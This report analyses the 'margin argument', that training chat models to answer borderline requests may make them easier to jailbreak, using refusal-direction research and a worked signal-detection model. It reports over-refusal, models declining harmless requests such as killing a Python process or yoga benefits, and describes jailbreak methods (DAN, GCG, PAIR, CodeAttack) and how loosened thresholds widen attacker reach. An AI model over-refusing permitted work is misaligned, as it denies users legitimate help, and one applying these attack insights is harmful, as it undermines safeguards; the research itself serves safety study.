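# The margin argument: whether answering borderline requests also lets jailbreak prompts through

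## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Developers train AI chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline some requests, but the models also decline many harmless requests that look harmful. According to the margin argument, training a model to answer more of these harmless requests also makes it easier to trick into answering harmful ones. The name comes from machine learning, where an example's margin is its distance from the line between a classifier's two categories.

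### Refusal and over-refusal

A language model is first trained to predict text, and it has no particular tendency to refuse requests until later training adds one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example refusals of harmful prompts, and preference or reward optimisation, where the model generates answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) say in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* that a model has already learned what harmful content looks like from its first training, and that safety training has to teach it where the limits are.

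The limits come from a policy, the developer's rules about what the model should do. A harmful request is one the model should refuse under the policy. Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the policy permits. *The Refusal Training Gap* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example "How do I kill a Python process?", where "kill" means to stop a running program. The word matches a pattern of refusal that the model learned from thousands of prompts closer to real harm. A borderline request resembles a harmful one, as this does, but the policy permits it or leaves it to judgement.

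*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* uses the term "refusal trigger" for cues like "kill", which are harmless features of the training prompts that the model comes to associate with refusal. Refusal training can make a model refuse far more safe prompts. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Although the refusal training covered only politics, unsafe answers on three general tests of harmfulness fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Refusals also rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a test that includes 250 safe prompts with alarming wording.

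Developers have good reasons to bring such figures down. A model that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* that frustrated users may turn against the values that the refusals protect. Some products cannot work without fine distinctions. López-Ávila and colleagues describe a hypothetical civics tutor that must decline to write targeted propaganda about an election but still answer factual questions about it. The obvious remedy is to collect borderline requests, write helpful answers to them, and train the model on those answers. The margin argument is about whether this training also makes the model more likely to answer jailbreak prompts.

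### Jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request that someone has reworded or extended so that the model answers it. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) defines jailbreaking more broadly, as any way of getting around a model's built-in safety mechanisms, including retraining the model, but the margin argument is only about prompts.

Early jailbreak prompts such as "DAN" were role-play scripts that people wrote by hand. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an algorithm that searches for a string of characters to append to the request so that the model begins its reply by agreeing. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target model's replies. CodeAttack hides the request inside code for the model to complete. Researchers score all these techniques by attack success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that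 get a harmful answer.

GCG and PAIR search for a jailbreak by trying a wording, measuring how close it came to succeeding, and adjusting it. The search has a limit, because a prompt that changes too much no longer asks for the harmful thing. The attack reach is how far an attacker can move a harmful prompt towards compliance while it still asks for the same thing.

### Activations and the refusal direction

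Describing prompts in terms of lines and distances requires a space in which to place them. Prompts can be close in wording, in meaning, or in how a model processes them, and most research on refusal uses the last. A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of typically thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so every prompt has a location at every layer.

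Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in that space with a very simple tool. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded x(t), the activation for prompt t at a given layer and at a token just after the end of the instruction. They then took one average from the other:

r = μ − ν, where μ = (1/128) Σ x(t) over the harmful prompts, and ν = (1/128) Σ x(t) over the harmless prompts.

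The vector r, the refusal direction, points from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate for each layer and token position and kept the one that controlled refusal best. When they removed the component along r from every activation, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding r to the activations of harmless requests caused refusals. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

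A single direction is a simplification. *HARC* (2026) finds that a model's signal for "this is harmful" and its signal for "refuse this" are separable directions. A direction computed from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts will tend to mix the two. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the narrowness of the refusal direction in one small model, OLMo-2 1B, to training data in which nearly all refusals begin alike. More varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions. The geometry therefore depends partly on how developers write their training data, and it may differ between models.

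### The refusal boundary and the margin

The refusal boundary is the set of prompts for which a model is as likely to refuse as to comply. If refusal depended on only one direction, with r̂ as that direction scaled to length one, each prompt would have a score s = r̂ · x, and the model would tend to refuse when s exceeded some threshold b. The boundary would be the flat surface s = b, and a prompt's margin, its distance from the boundary, would be |s − b|.

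A margin is meaningful only in a specified space, such as wording or the model's activations. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a word or two away from a violent question but might be far from it in activations, so similar wording is not evidence that the model represents two prompts similarly.

The policy's boundary also differs from the model's. López-Ávila and colleagues write the policy as a function equal to 1 for every prompt that the model should refuse and 0 for every other prompt. Training produces a probability of refusal anywhere between 0 and 1, which rises more gradually and can be raised for permitted prompts too. The model's boundary is therefore a band of prompts for which refusal is partly a matter of chance.

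Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gives a rough idea of the band's width. He put 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is). For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the grade changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Some of those changes were errors by the language model that graded the replies. The rest were real changes in the replies, and a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B found them by far the most common on requests for copyrighted text. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests whether refusals also change when a prompt is paraphrased. An attacker can exploit the band by repeating prompts, since one with a one-in-five chance of an answer needs only a few attempts.

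### Three premises and a conclusion

With these terms the margin argument is short.

1. Borderline requests lie near the refusal boundary.
2. Training a model to answer borderline requests moves the boundary over a whole region, including towards harmful prompts.
3. Attackers push harmful prompts up to the boundary, so many of them lie just beyond it, where the model still refuses.

Therefore the loosened model answers some of those harmful prompts.

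Suppose a developer trains a model to answer several thousand questions like the one about the Python process. The model becomes slightly less likely to refuse anything that sounds like an attack on a computer. Before the training, it refused, by a narrow margin, a request for malware that an attacker had wrapped in a story about a debugging class. After the training, it writes the malware, even though the developer didn't train it on anything harmful.

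According to the argument, the new model will still refuse a blunt request for malware, because blunt requests have large margins and a small movement of the boundary leaves them on the refused side. A developer who tested only with blunt requests could therefore find no loss of safety even though the model had become easier to jailbreak. The argument also assumes a threshold shift, which is a change in how readily the model refuses any request (measured by the criterion c). It assumes no offsetting gain in discrimination, the model's ability to tell harmful requests from permitted ones (measured by d′).

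### Where the picture comes from

The tension between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was known before the geometric argument. Li and colleagues trace it to Anthropic's 2022 work on training assistants from human feedback. They also cite a 2024 comparison of 32 models by Justin Cui and colleagues, in which the safer models refused harmless requests more often.

The idea that both kinds of error occur near a single boundary developed in 2025. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) described "boundary-safe" queries, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body, whose activations are close to those of harmful requests. They studied the margin argument in reverse, with defences that made models harder to jailbreak also making them refuse such questions. Zhang and colleagues similarly described a dilemma in which curbing jailbreaks inevitably raises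 over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest picture, in which harmful prompts cross a "safety decision boundary" from one side and harmless prompts from the other.

Most of the people who use this picture do not draw the margin argument's conclusion. Pan and colleagues expect a more accurate boundary to reduce both errors together. Li and colleagues describe safety and usefulness as a seesaw, but report that training on both borderline and harmful requests mostly keeps the two in balance. In their experiment, a model trained only on borderline requests avoided unsafe answers 72.6% of the time, against 97.9% for one trained only on harmful requests. Both models started with no safety training, so the comparison shows how a boundary forms, not what happens when a developer loosens an existing one.

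Two papers from February 2026 come closer. Both are about steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) use the term "safety margin" and give the algebra. If refusal depends on whether a score w · h passes a threshold, where h is the activation and w a fixed vector, then adding αv to h changes every score by α(w · v). A large enough change toward compliance moves harmful prompts across the threshold. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering for compliance raised the success rate of one automated attack from 77% to 95%. But they derived their vector from ordinary harmless instructions, so their argument doesn't involve borderline requests.

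In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to answer borderline requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used several methods that also aimed to preserve refusal of harmful requests. One method, which used a difference of averages much like the refusal direction, raised the share of borderline requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 84% to 92%. The model's rate of safe responses fell from 97% to 93% on plain harmful requests, and from 55% to 27% on harmful requests with a jailbreak text in front. Goyal and Daumé III attribute the larger drop to the jailbreak text moving a harmful request towards the region of harmless ones, where the steering vector promotes compliance.

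This comes closest to stating the whole argument in one place, but it leaves out an essential step. The margin argument holds that training moves the boundary over a whole region. Here, the boundary moves that way because vector steering of this kind shifts every activation equally. No single source seems to state all three premises about training and draw the conclusion from them.

### How the premises can fail

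Each premise can be false while the other two are true.

Borderline requests might not be near the boundary. A model could refuse the Python question because of one trigger word and otherwise treat it as an ordinary programming question. Breaking the link between that word and refusal would then fix the problem without necessarily making the model more likely to answer disguised requests for malware. Borderline requests could also lie deep among the harmful ones, and shifting the threshold far enough to answer them would then let through many more harmful requests than the argument suggests. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of this overlap when they trained a simple classifier on activations to separate malicious from benign prompts, and it classified over-refused prompts as malicious.

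Training might change the boundary's shape instead of moving the whole boundary. A network with billions of parameters can learn to answer one kind of request while still refusing similar ones. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to keep the two groups of activations apart. The success rate of a multi-turn attack called ActorAttack fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, the same as with an established defence called circuit breaking. Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 6.8% to 8.4%, compared with 23.6% under circuit breaking, but it doubled on PHTest, another set of borderline prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) tested the effect this report is about, and reports that Qwen2.5-7B became harder to jailbreak after training on borderline prompts.

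Jailbreak prompts might not gather just beyond the line. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, compared over 32,000 prompts in Vicuna-7B and rejected the idea of a single straight line. They argue that harmful prompts occupy a closed region, and that jailbreak prompts fall outside it, where the model is less sensitive to harm. They could make the model answer by pushing activations far enough in random directions. If that is right, an attacker may leave the region on a side with no borderline requests nearby, and moving the boundary elsewhere would not help him. *HARC* suggests another possibility, that CodeAttack prompts land among benign ones, so far over the line that the model would have answered them even before the boundary moved. The margin argument requires harmful prompts in the strip that the boundary moves across, and the number of them there determines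 how much harm the loosening does.

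## A worked model with one score and one threshold

With a small mathematical model, we can count the harmful prompts that a loosened refusal boundary lets through. The model assumes all three premises, so the conclusion follows by arithmetic. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real system.

### Scores, a threshold and an attacker

Suppose a language model gives every prompt a harm score, a single number that is higher for prompts that look more harmful. The model refuses when the score is above a threshold t and answers otherwise. (The earlier formula for the refusal boundary called the threshold b. From here on it is t, and b stands for the attack reach.)

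The scores of borderline requests follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, written N(1,1). The scores of harmful requests in plain wording follow N(3,1). These harmful requests score two units higher on average, but the distributions overlap, so some borderline requests score higher than some harmful ones.

An attacker can lower the score of a harmful request by b before it stops asking for the same thing. If he does this to every harmful request, the whole curve slides down to N(3 − b, 1). Writing Φ(x) for the share of an N(0,1) curve that lies below x:

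share of borderline requests refused = 1 − Φ(t − 1)

share of harmful prompts answered = Φ(t + b − 3)

The second formula depends on the threshold and the reach only through their sum, t + b. Raising the threshold by half a unit therefore helps the attacker exactly as much as an extra half unit of reach would, which is the margin argument in its simplest form.

Sliding the curve has a precedent in statistics. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) considers two normally distributed classes and an adversary who can shift each example by a limited amount. The best classifier against this adversary is the same as the best classifier with no adversary and the two means closer together. That adversary moves examples of both classes, whereas in the model used here only the harmful requests move. *Mission Impossible* (2024) puts a similar limit on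 people who jailbreak language models. Its adversary can move the probabilities of a model's outputs at most a distance ε towards harmful answers, so the limit applies to the outputs rather than to a harm score.

Some real systems have a score and an adjustable threshold. In *Refusal Tokens*, researchers trained Llama-3 8B to begin each refusal with a special marker, then let the model produce the marker only when its probability exceeded a chosen value. Changing that value raised or lowered the rates of correct and mistaken refusals together, without retraining. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a safeguard for Claude models in which a first check that uses little compute scores each exchange and sends it to a second classifier if the score exceeds a threshold. In a month's trial on production traffic, the first check sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and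 the whole system refused 0.05% of queries. An ordinary chat model has no adjustable threshold, but the margin argument assumes that training it on borderline requests has the same effect as changing one.

### The cost at different reaches

At a threshold of 1.0, the model refuses half of all borderline requests. A developer who thinks this is too many trains the model to answer more of them, which raises the threshold to 1.5 and lowers the refusal rate for these requests to 31%. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the model answers before and after this training.

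| Prompts | Answered at t = 1.0 | Answered at t = 1.5 | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| Harmful, plain wording (b = 0) | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| Harmful, b = 1.5 | 30.9% | 50.0% | 19.1 |
| Harmful, b = 3 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| Harmful, b = 4 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |

The third row is easy to check by hand. With a reach of 1.5, the harmful prompts have a mean score of 1.5. The old threshold is half a standard deviation below that mean, and 30.9% of a bell curve lies below that point. The new threshold is at the mean, so half of the harmful prompts get an answer.

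The increase is the part of the harmful curve between the two thresholds, and it is largest when the curve is centred midway between them. Here this happens at b = 1.75, where the increase is 19.7 points. Loosening the threshold therefore helps attackers of moderate ability most. An attacker with a much shorter reach can bring few prompts down to the new threshold, while one with a much longer reach could already get most of his prompts past the old one.

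Compliance would rise by only 4.4 points in a test with plain harmful requests, against 19.1 for jailbreak prompts with a reach of 1.5. A careful tester might still notice the increase, because compliance with plain requests would nearly triple. But the most blatant requests probably score well above 3. If a test set of such requests had a mean score of 5, the share answered would rise from 0.003% to 0.02%, and a developer testing a few hundred of them would expect no failures before or after the change. An attacker with a reach of 3.5 would succeed on 50% of those same requests, up from 31%.

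Tests with overwhelming attacks are just as uninformative. At b = 4, the attack success rate was already 97.7%, so it had almost no room to rise. A developer who wants to detect the effect needs attacks that sometimes fail against the original model.

Keeping the old level of safety by moving the threshold alone would make the model refuse 93% of borderline requests. The developer would have to lower the threshold from 1.0 to −0.5 to hold an attacker with a reach of 1.5 to the 2.3% success rate that plain requests have. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) uses this kind of calculation to judge defences with an adjustable threshold. It sets the threshold just strict enough to catch every successful jailbreak in the test, then counts refusals on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. A defence counts as broken if the model would have to refuse more than 5% of those requests.

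These figures are shares of each type of prompt, and a service may receive far more of one type than the other. If it receives 10,000 borderline requests for every 10 jailbreak prompts with a reach of 1.5, raising the threshold produces about 1,900 more useful answers and 2 more harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful answers would enable people to do.

### Old prompts and new attacks

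Loosening the threshold can help an attacker in two ways. The static effect is that jailbreak prompts that used to fail now work without changes. The adaptive effect is that new attacks take less effort, because the attacker doesn't have to lower a request's score as far.

To measure the static effect, a developer could save a set of jailbreak prompts from tests of the original model and run them again, unchanged, after training. In the example with b = 1.5, 69% of the prompts failed the first time. After training, the model answers 28% of those failed prompts, the ones with scores between 1.0 and 1.5.

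The adaptive effect shows up only if attackers write new prompts for the new model. A harmful request with a score of 3 used to need two units of disguise, and now it needs one and a half. Economists and computer scientists have studied this kind of response as "strategic classification". The 2015 paper *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, defines a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs, and the other may then change his input, with a penalty for the change. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2 to him, so he makes the change only if the penalty is less than 2. If the penalty is proportional to the distance moved, he will move his input only up to a fixed distance. One of the paper's examples is a spammer whose message links to malware. Removing the link would get the message past a filter more easily but would defeat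 the message's purpose.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proves that a rational player who knows the rule perfectly either leaves his input alone or moves it exactly to the boundary. Attackers like this would leave no failed disguises just above the threshold. With a threshold of 1.0 and a reach of 1.5, they would disguise only requests that score up to 2.5, and every disguise would succeed. Rerunning their old prompts at a threshold of 1.5 would therefore produce no new successes. Raising the threshold would still help them, because requests scoring between 2.5 and 3.0, which are 19.1% of all harmful requests, would come within reach.

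So the static effect exists only because attackers are badly informed. Real attackers are, and methods such as GCG and PAIR produce many near misses. But the conclusion doesn't require the third premise, that many harmful prompts lie just beyond the boundary. It requires only that some harmful requests were slightly too far from the boundary for an attacker to move them across it. A developer who reruns only saved jailbreak prompts could therefore miss most of the jailbreaks that answering borderline requests makes possible.

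When attackers can eventually succeed with almost any request, effort is a better measure of safety than success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Expert testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in each model, but it took them 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. Final success rates alone would have made the two models look about equally safe.

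Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, explain how a developer could turn such measurements into an estimate of risk. Hired testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain for each amount of time spent. The developer then combines this curve with an estimate of how long people who want to cause harm would keep trying. To apply the same reasoning to the score model, suppose that the share of attackers willing to go as far as x units is e^(−x). For a request with a score of 3, 13.5% of attackers would make the 2-unit effort that the old threshold requires, and 22.3% would make the 1.5-unit effort that the new one requires. The choice of curve is arbitrary, but the share would increase under any curve that falls between 1.5 and 2 units.

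### Threshold shift and discrimination

So far, the developer has moved the threshold without changing discrimination. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* describes it as a framework for any judgement based on noisy evidence, such as whether a medical test indicates disease or whether a defendant is guilty. The accuracy of these judgements depends on how distinguishable the possibilities are and how cautious the person deciding is.

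For refusals, a harmful request is the signal, and a refusal reports that the signal is present. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses (the hit rate) and F the share of borderline requests that it refuses (the false-alarm rate). Let z be the inverse of Φ, which converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. The usual formulas, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are a standard reference, are

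d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first measures discrimination, which is the distance between the average scores of harmful and borderline requests in standard deviations. The second, the criterion c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means the model refuses more. Since z is infinite for a share of 0% or 100%, researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total number of requests before calculating the shares.

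The worked example gives these values for plain harmful requests:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, t = 1.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Threshold raised to 1.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Threshold raised to 1.5, harmful mean raised to 3.5 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 2.5 | −0.75 |

The second row shows the situation in the margin argument. The threshold has moved while discrimination has stayed the same, so the developer gets fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. As long as d′ stays at 2.0, H equals Φ(z(F) + 2), so any threshold that lowers F also lowers H.

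In these terms, an attack reduces discrimination. A reach of 1.5 brings the average harmful prompt within half a unit of the average borderline one, which lowers d′ from 2.0 to 0.5. With a reach of 4, d′ is −2.0, so the average disguised harmful prompt scores as safer than the average borderline request.

In the third row, the same training that raised the threshold has also raised the average score of harmful requests by half a unit. The model refuses as few borderline requests as in the second row and as many harmful ones as in the first. The attack success rate returns to its first-row value at every reach, because the harmful scores have risen by as much as the threshold. At b = 1.5, for instance, it is 31% again. If the harmful mean rises only to 3.25, the success rate at b = 1.5 is 40%, so only part of the increase is reversed.

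Training would produce the same refusal rates if it lowered the borderline mean from 1 to 0.5 and left the threshold and the harmful scores unchanged. d′ and c are the same in both cases because they depend only on relative positions. Training that lowered only the borderline scores would let the model answer the Python question without making it more likely to help with malware. *Refusal Tokens* recommends including harmless near misses in the training data for a similar reason, to help the model produce its refusal marker only when it should.

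However, the cancellation works only if the higher score carries over to disguised requests, so d′ needs to be measured with jailbreak prompts. A model could become more sensitive to plain requests for malware but not to requests for malware placed inside a story about a debugging class. A developer who calculated d′ from plain requests would then see it rise to 2.5, even though the success rate of disguised requests still rose to 50%.

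*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction for defences against jailbreaks. It calls a general rise in refusals a "safety shift" and a widening gap between refusals of harmful and benign queries "harmfulness discrimination". The researchers asked models that read both text and images whether they would refuse each query, and compared the probabilities of refusal with and without a defence. Safety reminders and additional safety training mostly produced a safety shift, while rewording or summarising the query before the model answered it widened the gap.

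Real training can change both the threshold and d′. In one of Long and colleagues' tests, on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning for safety raised the share of harmful queries that the model blocked from 14% to 50%. It also lowered the share of harmless queries that it answered from 97% to 88%. By the formulas, c fell from 1.5 to 0.6, a large threshold shift, but d′ also rose, from 0.8 to 1.2. The margin argument is about training that loosens a model, and under these formulas such training need not undo both changes.

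Interventions much weaker than training can move the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found that an operator's standing instructions to a model can do this (*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*), and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that attaching a blank image to a request can too (*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*).

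### The assumptions

The formulas for d′ and c assume that harmful and borderline scores have the same spread. If they don't, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in discrimination. Suppose the harmful scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. At the original threshold, the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 50% of borderline ones, which gives a d′ of 1.0. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers these rates to 77% and 31%, and d′ rises to 1.25 even though only the threshold has moved. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* describes this bias in psychology, where an observer who can detect a signal may appear unable to if their criterion is lenient enough.

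One remedy is to measure H and F at several thresholds. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* explains how psychologists do this by asking people how confident they are in each answer. Studies of language models often have less information. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that they drew each model's curve from the equal-spread formula and didn't vary a threshold directly. They add that d′ depends on which requests are in the test and how difficult they are, so values from different test sets are hard to compare. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which concerns when models should act, instead gives every question its own evidence score and finds where on that scale a model switches from no to yes, and how steeply.

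The bell curves also assume that scores are spread smoothly, with many prompts near the threshold. Results from Gondil (2026), *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, give a reason to doubt this. Gondil tested four large models on 300 requests at five levels of harm, and reports that they refused 0.3% of borderline requests and 57% of requests at the next level up, "likely harmful". If both levels had bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, their means would be almost three units apart, and the threshold would be close to the upper one. Raising the threshold by half a unit would barely change refusals of borderline requests, which are already rare, but would cut refusals of likely harmful ones from 57% to 37%.

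Gondil used three wordings of each request, so the share of wordings a model refused would nearly always be none, a third, two thirds or all. This design can't really support his conclusion that models switch sharply from answering to refusing, which he bases on finding almost no requests that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time. Depending on the model, between 18 and 75 of the 300 requests fell into his wider boundary zone, where the model refused some wordings and answered others.

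Three more assumptions do most of the work in the argument.

The worked model puts everything that affects refusal into a single score, and an attacker can succeed only by lowering it. If a language model's activations contain several signals that bear on refusal, a jailbreak prompt might suppress one while training on borderline requests changes another. The threshold could then rise without affecting the attack. Researchers can test the single-score assumption by checking whether borderline requests and jailbreak prompts approach the refusal boundary from the same direction.

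In this model, training is assumed to raise the threshold by the same amount for every prompt, whatever its subject or wording. If the developer's examples were all about software and the threshold rose only for software questions, requests for help with fraud would be unaffected. If thresholds differed by subject, a developer could also be strict on subjects where few legitimate questions come close to the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that this may be one reason some kinds of misuse are easier to defend against than others. The evidence on whether the threshold rises equally for every prompt comes from models trained on one kind of borderline request and tested on harmful requests of other kinds.

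In this worked model, every attacker has the same reach, b, and can lower every request's score by that amount both before and after the training. In practice, reach varies with the attacker's skill and patience and with the request. Repeated attempts extend it where refusal is partly random. If the score varies between attempts with a standard deviation of half a unit, the lowest of 20 attempts will average about 0.9 units below the prompt's usual score. Training can also reduce reach. If training the model to answer borderline requests also taught it to recognise disguises, so that b fell from 1.5 to 1.0 as the threshold rose to 1.5, the attack success rate would stay at 31%.

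## What the theory of classifier margins supports

In the worked model, prompts lie on a line and attackers can push harmful ones towards a threshold. Both ideas come from older research on classifiers, mostly on images, loan applications or spam. Some of its results make the margin argument plausible, but they hold under conditions that refusals may not meet.

### The maximum-margin classifier

Suppose that training examples belong to two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1, and that a flat surface can separate the classes without error. Usually many surfaces can. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, build on a method from the 1960s that picks the surface with the widest gap on either side. If the surface is w · x + a = 0, the method finds the shortest vector w for which

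y(w · x + a) ≥ 1 for every training example x.

The gap is then 2/|w| wide. The examples at its edges, where the left side equals 1, are called support vectors. They alone determine the surface, so removing any other example would not move it.

A surface that depends on few training examples (its support vectors) tends to work well on new ones. According to Cortes and Vapnik, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and on real problems they found ratios as low as 0.03. For classes that overlap, their "soft margin" version tolerates some errors on the training examples but penalizes them.

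Since the closest examples determine the boundary, new borderline examples can move it. Suppose the highest-scoring permitted request in the training data has a harm score of 1 and the lowest-scoring harmful one has a score of 3. The margin is widest when the boundary is halfway between them, at 2. The developer then adds a permitted request that scores 2.4, which the model had been refusing. The boundary moves to 2.7, and the harmful request's margin shrinks from 1 to 0.3. An attacker who can lower a request's score by 0.5 could not get the harmful request past the old boundary but can get it past the new one.

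This example illustrates the margin argument, but it depends on each prompt having only one score. If each prompt also has a second feature, with the old examples at (1, 0) and (3, 0) and the new one at (2.4, 2), the boundary tilts instead of sliding. The harmful request keeps a margin of 0.82, and an attacker who can lower only the first score must still lower it by a full unit to get the request answered, as before. The more the borderline requests differ from harmful ones in some other respect, the less answering them reduces the margin.

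The bound on errors also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Attackers choose prompts because the model gets them wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary prompts does not guarantee a low error rate on jailbreak prompts.

### Ordinary error and boundary error

To bring attackers in, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, let them move each example by a distance of up to ε. The ordinary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong with no attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The robust error is the share that it gets wrong under the best available attack, and it is the sum of the other two:

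robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The equation holds for every classifier, because it only divides the vulnerable examples into those the classifier already gets wrong and those an attack could make it get wrong.

In the worked model, only harmful requests move, and the attack reach of 1.5 corresponds to ε. Borderline requests therefore have ordinary error but no boundary error. The table splits the earlier figures into these two kinds of error.

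| | t = 1.0 | t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline requests: ordinary error | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| Harmful requests: ordinary error | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmful requests: boundary error | 28.6% | 43.3% |
| Harmful requests: robust error | 30.9% | 50.0% |

About three quarters of the increase in harmful answers is boundary error, which a test with plain requests can't detect. In a test set with equal numbers of borderline and harmful requests, loosening the threshold lowers overall ordinary error from 26% to 19% but leaves robust error at 40%. A developer who measured only ordinary error would see an improvement and miss that the model still makes just as many mistakes under attack.

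Zhang, Xing and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the two goals conflict. Points are spread evenly along a line, and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has no ordinary error, but an attacker can flip all its answers. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error. A language model that refuses everything is like this second classifier.

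However, the equation doesn't imply that lower ordinary error brings higher boundary error. Two classifiers can both label every training example correctly while one boundary runs much closer to the examples than the other. TRADES, the training method in the same paper, adds a penalty when the classifier's output for an example differs from its output for the worst nearby variant, which pushes the boundary away from the data. On images, it reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most about 47% for the earlier defences in the comparison.

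Some evidence suggests that distance from a boundary also matters for refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures a prompt's margin as the gap between a classifier's score and its threshold. Harmless prompts that models began to refuse after a safety intervention had smaller margins than those the models kept answering. However, that intervention made models stricter, and the margin argument is about loosening them.

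### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the label.

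With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses the average, making this classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ against this attack, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

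A wide margin does not protect the classifier here. With slightly more informative weak features, Cortes and Vapnik's soft-margin classifier scores above 99% on ordinary examples and below 1% under attack. This is partly because the margin and the attacker's limit use different measures of distance. The classifier maximises straight-line distance, and shifting 10,000 features by 0.06 each moves an example a straight-line distance of 6. The attacker's limit applies to each feature separately, so the same change counts as only 0.06.

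Refusals could have a similar structure. What a request asks for would be the strong feature, and its vocabulary and tone would be the weak ones. A model that relied on the weak features would do well on ordinary prompts and fail when an attacker changed the wording throughout. But this analogy doesn't clearly favour the margin argument. The vocabulary of borderline requests is misleading, so training on them could teach a model to rely on vocabulary less, which might make it harder to jailbreak.

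*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this problem doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In a two-feature version of the problem, it considers an example whose strong feature already has the wrong sign. After the attack, the other feature has the wrong sign too, and the result looks much more like a typical member of the other class, so it is doubtful whether the classifier has made a mistake.

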